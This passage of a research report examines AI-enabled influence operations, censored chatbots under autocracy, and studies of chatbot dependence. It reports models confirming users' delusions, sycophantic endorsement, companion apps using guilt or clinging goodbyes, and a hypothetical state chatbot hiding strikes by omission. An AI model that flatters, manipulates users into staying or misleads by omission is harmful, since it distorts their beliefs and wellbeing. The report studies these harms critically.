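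The operation got this rating for a trick that needed little AI. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russians claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and got schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Polish outlet reported on one event, and a Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering the country. Only a minority of the operation's work was AI-generated, and the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors.

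An Iranian operation used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to editors under seven invented names. About a dozen outlets published nearly 100 of the articles. The operation also produced batches of political comments, but Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* says OpenAI found little evidence of much engagement with them. A Chinese campaign against OpenAI stayed on one platform, and most of its posts also attracted little or no visible reaction.

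Producing more text did not reliably bring more readers. Campaigns did better when they got an established outlet to publish their stories. Even the Polish politician's remark shows only that the story reached him, not that it made any voter think worse of Ukraine. The operators' own reports are unreliable because the operators exaggerated their results and even asked ChatGPT to find events they could falsely take credit for.

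These disclosures probably miss the most careful operators. OpenAI can ban only accounts it detects, and it can't see what a ministry does with a downloaded model. Its findings also mostly concern foreign audiences, whereas a ruler who fears a revolt wants to influence his own citizens.

In a case from February 2026, OpenAI found an account linked to Chinese law enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded the user was part of a large, sustained effort to suppress dissent. MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026) describes thousands of fake accounts that reported dissidents to social media companies for breaking the rules. If a company removes a dissident's account, his followers stop hearing from him, even though nobody has persuaded them of anything.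 ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but according to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*, related work continued with other tools.

### Does this make autocracies stronger?

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that AI can't give a dictator reliable control. Their argument concerns systems that predict who is dangerous, which need a threshold for flagging people. If the threshold is low, the police harass many innocent people and make new enemies, but if it is high, they miss real opponents.

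Better technology doesn't remove the problem, because active dissidents are rare. In a city of 10 million people where one in 10,000 is a real threat, a system that is right 99% of the time will flag 990 of the 1,000 threats, along with about 100,000 people who have done nothing.

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's policy on COVID-19. An app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and a red code could confine someone to their home. Some people got red codes by mistake and couldn't appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned codes red to stop bank customers from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. In October, banners attacking Xi appeared on a bridge in Beijing. In November, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper in what became known as the "White Paper" protests. On 7 December, the government announced its most sweeping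 relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began. It also detained or pressured some protesters.

The protests show that a heavily monitored and censored population can rebel, in this report's sense, and win a concession. They are weaker evidence about prediction errors. Jennifer Pan told Truex that the backlash came because the lockdowns had made daily life worse for much of the population, so an accurate app enforcing the same lockdowns might have provoked the same anger. Pan also argues that Chinese officials accept many false alarms to avoid missing a real threat, which works for them as long as the false alarms affect few people.

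Censoring a chatbot involves a similar trade-off, but the mistakes do much less harm. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for advice on visiting a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao. Such a refusal annoys a tourist, but an error in a health code can confine someone to their flat, so a government can tolerate far more errors in a chatbot.

The main argument that censored chatbots strengthen autocracies is that they keep discontented people isolated from one another. Workers in ten cities might each be thinking of striking over unpaid wages and ask a chatbot whether anyone else is. If it replies that it has no information, each group may conclude that it is alone. Pan and Xu point out that a chatbot usually gives a reply, which makes the censorship harder to notice than a blocked website. An open refusal may still make people suspicious, so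 a smooth answer that leaves out the strikes would probably serve the government better. If this worked, it would prevent common knowledge of discontent without improving anyone's opinion of the government.

The White Paper protests suggest that a state-controlled chatbot can't hide a grievance that people have experienced themselves. The protesters' blank sheets contained nothing for a censor to remove, and everyone in the crowd knew what they meant because they had all lived through the lockdowns. A chatbot could more easily hide an official's corruption or a strike in another province.

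Arguments that AI could make dictatorship last usually assume that a ruler controls the systems most people rely on. China's rules come close to giving its government that control, but the protests of November 2022 can't show how people would behave under it. ChatGPT was launched only that month, so the protesters had to learn about one another without chatbots.

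## Usage data and case reports on dependence on chatbots

In the persuasion experiments, people typically talked to a model once, for less than 15 minutes. Outside the laboratory, some people talk to the same chatbot every day for months and tell it things they tell nobody else. The Unification Church needed weeks of workshops to turn a guest into a member, so a chatbot might also need time to make someone dependent on it. Since researchers can't ethically try to make people dependent, the evidence comes mainly from records of ordinary use and from cases that reached doctors, courts or journalists.

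### A week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues, a team that included Anthropic staff, analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could leave a user worse off by her own standards:

- *Reality distortion:* she comes to believe something false, for instance because the model confirms that the government is plotting against her.
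- *Value judgment distortion:* she lets the model decide what is right or wrong, such as whether her partner is a bad person.
- *Action distortion:* she hands over personal decisions, for instance by sending her partner messages that the model wrote word for word.

This comes close to the fourth test for a loss, harm that a person would reject if informed. But researchers can rarely tell from a conversation what someone values or did afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for harm. A doctor could similarly harm a patient who relies on her advice, but usually helps.

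A small Claude model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable one then rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. To protect users' privacy, the researchers worked with summaries of similar conversations.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048%, and signs that the user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message they regretted, appeared in 0.018%. Many users probably never return to tell the chatbot about their regrets, so the true figures may be higher.

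About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

The model seldom invented the false beliefs. More often, a user raised a suspicion, the model agreed emphatically, and the user built on its answer. In one group of conversations, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting the user, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". Most users who acted on a false belief showed no regret and kept believing it.

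Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average, and so did those in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. The share was below average only when there were signs that the user had acted or judged against their own values, probably because those signs often included regret.

In the same ratings data, which cover more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, the problem grew over time and rose sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't establish why. The rise occurred within personal topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain it. It roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but was too gradual for the release to be the whole cause. The people giving ratings may also have changed. As models make fewer simple mistakes, programmers have less to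 complain about, so personal conversations become a larger share of those rated.

### Problems with using a model as the judge

The rates depend on how accurately one Claude model classifies another's conversations. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard because the scale has only four levels. A program that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

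Small errors matter because severe ratings are so rare. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. When screening for users who treated Claude as a master, the model also mistakenly flagged conversations in which users made Claude call *them* "Master". Other errors would lower the count, since the first screening step missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings.

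The rates are also per conversation, not per person. If severe cases were spread evenly, someone who had 1,000 conversations a year would have about a 53% chance of having at least one that year. If most came from a few thousand very troubled people, almost everyone else would have none. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they can't tell which is closer to the truth.

### Flattery and the feeling of being right

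*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too much. It may arise because developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people like to hear that they are right.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When given 2,000 Reddit posts in which forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

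To measure how a model's approval affects users, the researchers had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives, over eight rounds, with a model that either approved of what they had done or did not. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the approving version felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Two further experiments, with 1,605 people and imaginary conflicts, found larger effects. In one of them, whether people were told the advice came from a human or an AI made no clear difference, as in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment.

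In an earlier version of the article, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants who had talked to the flattering chatbot about a conflict of their own trusted it 8% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

These experiments don't compare flattery with neutral advice. In the live experiment, the researchers instructed the second version to treat the person's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may therefore come from people who lost confidence after being criticised, or who disliked the critic. The results also don't show who was right, since people brought conflicts that nobody else had judged.

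### Four weeks with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week experiment by researchers from OpenAI and MIT, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, problematic use and *emotional dependence*, which means needing the chatbot for comfort and feeling distress without it.

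None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on every outcome, whichever condition they were assigned. Those who trusted it more or felt more drawn to it were also more dependent on it.

Only the first result comes from random assignment. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, but people who became lonely for other reasons, such as the end of a marriage, may also have started using the chatbot more. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show what would have happened without one. With nine combinations of conditions and only about 110 people in each, it could also have missed modest effects. Still, the first result counts against the idea that a warm voice and a month of personal conversation are enough to make an ordinary person dependent.

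### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, and many earn more the longer their users stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how such apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had a language model pose as a user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps.

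On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some companions made the user feel guilty ("I exist solely for you"), some hinted at a secret the user would miss, and some described grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no such replies, so a companion app can do without them. The other companies may not have planned them, though, because a model that has learned from romantic fiction might write clingy replies without being instructed to.

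De Freitas and colleagues then had 1,161 people chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. The table shows the results for three of those replies.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds in the chat | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.9 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 |

The article's summary accurately reports that engagement increased by up to 14 times, but this amounts to about three messages. People kept chatting because they were curious or angry, rather than because they enjoyed it or felt guilty. In a sample of those who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters said again that they wanted to leave. Many stayed polite, and one person offered to come back after eight that evening.

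The most clingy replies also put people off. In a separate experiment, participants who read "I exist solely for you" rated their inclination to stop using the app at 70 out of 100, compared with 46 for a neutral reply. Hinting at a secret did not have this effect, so a company that wanted to keep its users would do better to make them curious. In another experiment, this tactic worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, which suggests that it does not depend on an emotional bond.

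### Delusions and deaths

The most serious harms appear only in individual cases. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after about ten months of intensive conversations with characters on Character.AI, one of the apps De Freitas and colleagues tested. His mother alleged in a lawsuit that the app had made him dependent and contributed to his death. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court ruled on her claims.

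The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had drawn him away from his family and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Records can establish what was said in the conversations, but it is much harder to establish whether Adam would have lived without the chatbot, because people in despair may turn to a chatbot for the same reasons that put them in danger.

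Psychiatrists in San Francisco described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot, which told her she wasn't crazy. She had also gone without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant. Either can contribute to psychosis, and a single case report can't separate their effects from the chatbot's.

In 2025, the New York Times reported on Allan Brooks, a Canadian who spent about 300 hours in three weeks discussing a mathematical theory with ChatGPT. The chatbot assured him that the theory was revolutionary, even though he repeatedly asked whether it was real. He gave up the belief after consulting Google's Gemini, which responded that the theory was very unlikely to be true. Gemini's role resembled that of the ally in Asch's experiments, whose correct answers made participants less likely to conform to the group.

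*Characterizing the spiral*, an article on how such delusions might develop, cites research by Moore and colleagues on conversations in which chatbots endorsed users' delusions or told users they had grand significance. These replies were associated with longer conversations. The replies may have kept people talking, or longer conversations may have given the chatbots more chances to produce them.

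### Communities around a model

Some users have formed groups around such beliefs. In 2025, people on Reddit and Discord began sharing mystical texts that their chatbots had written about spirals, recursion and awakening. Some were convinced they had met a conscious being, and they shared prompts to bring out a similar character in other people's chatbots. Journalists called the movement "Spiralism" and sometimes described it as a cult. The posts don't show how many people believed the texts and how many were playing a game.

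Attachment to a chatbot can also lead people to act together. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users who thought of the old model as a friend or creative partner protested and signed petitions, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. It withdrew the model again in February 2026, despite another campaign. Users of the companion app Replika had earlier reported something like grief when the app's maker removed erotic role-play.

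These campaigners were loyal to a particular model but resisted the company that ran it. A government that provided a popular companion chatbot might likewise anger users if it changed the chatbot's personality to make it more patriotic.

### How far the resemblance to a cult goes

A flattering chatbot resembles the hosts who praised Eileen Barker's nose. But a high-control group usually follows praise with demands, and members learn that they can lose its approval by doubting. A sycophantic chatbot keeps approving of whatever the user does, which may harm the user's judgment but gives them no reason to obey.

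It is harder to judge whether chatbots isolate people. In conversations where users relied heavily on Claude, Sharma and colleagues found that about a quarter had no working support from other people. Some users dismissed therapy or their families as useless. Many of these people may have been alone already, whereas a sect cuts recruits off on purpose. Chatbot users can still contact anyone they like, and apart from allegations such as those of Raine's parents, there is little evidence that chatbots separate people from their friends.

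Commitments escalated in some conversations. Most of those with potential for reality distortion grew more extreme as they went on, much as a weekend workshop led to a month's stay, though the user often did most of the escalating. People who asked for moral verdicts or for messages to send came back for more answers, but they usually didn't let the chatbot decide more of their lives.

The biggest difference is doctrine. One of Lifton's criteria is a "sacred science" that every member must accept, but a sycophantic chatbot can tell one user that he is a prophet and another that she has solved physics. The Spiralists came closer to a shared doctrine because they exchanged texts and prompts.

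A chatbot that agrees with everyone is a problem for a ruler because it will also agree with dissidents. A man who suspects that officials stole his pension may come away more certain of it. To use the chatbot for propaganda, its operator would have to make it contradict him, but Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted a critical model less and were less keen to use it again. A government might get round this by having the chatbot sympathise with him about his pension and then tell him that nobody else is complaining.

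Chatbots also have no leader with a plan and no penalty for leaving. Companies that make companion apps may try to keep their users, but they want attention and subscriptions, not missionaries. Someone who deletes the app may miss it badly, but she keeps her job and savings, and nobody shuns her. A state could supply both the plan and the penalty, because it has a plan and can punish people. If it ran the chatbot, it could also read what users confessed. No published study has examined a state-run companion.

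### Counting cases and judging the danger

News reports and lawsuits can't show how common these harms are, because journalists and lawyers look for the worst cases and rarely describe lonely people who felt better after talking to a chatbot. ChatGPT alone had over 800 million weekly users in 2025. Suppose one adult in 5,000 develops a psychotic illness each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Among 800 million people, that would be 160,000 new cases a year, and many of those patients would have discussed their delusions with ChatGPT even if it had done them no harm.

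To estimate the rate of dependence, researchers would need to follow users and similar non-users over time, including those who have no problems. The withdrawal of a popular model could serve as a natural experiment, since the company rather than the users chooses the date. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companion chatbots, usefully separates risks that researchers have observed from those they infer from companies' incentives. It counts emotional reliance among some heavy users as observed, and treats the inferred risks as hypotheses to test rather than as established harms to the population.

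Some sceptics argue that dependence is a greater danger than a single persuasive conversation. They are probably right that one conversation seldom changes anything important. Most of the attitude change in the policy experiments faded within months. Older research on influence also found mostly modest effects. For example, agreeing to a small request makes someone only slightly more likely to agree to a larger one.

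The evidence on dependence is weaker, consisting mainly of correlations and individual cases, although the worst outcomes are far more serious. The one long randomised trial found no effect from the kinds of chatbot it compared. More contact may not bring more influence. In a 2017 review of experiments on repeated exposure, Montoya and colleagues found that people's liking for something peaked after 10 to 20 exposures and then declined. Those experiments mostly used stimuli such as pictures and words, which can't respond, so a chatbot that remembers a user's troubles may hold her interest for longer.

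None of these studies measured whether dependent users adopt a chatbot's political opinions or become less willing to protest. Dependence might reduce protest even if the chatbot never mentioned politics, because someone who spends her evenings with a chatbot may have fewer friends to follow into the kind of crowd Granovetter described.
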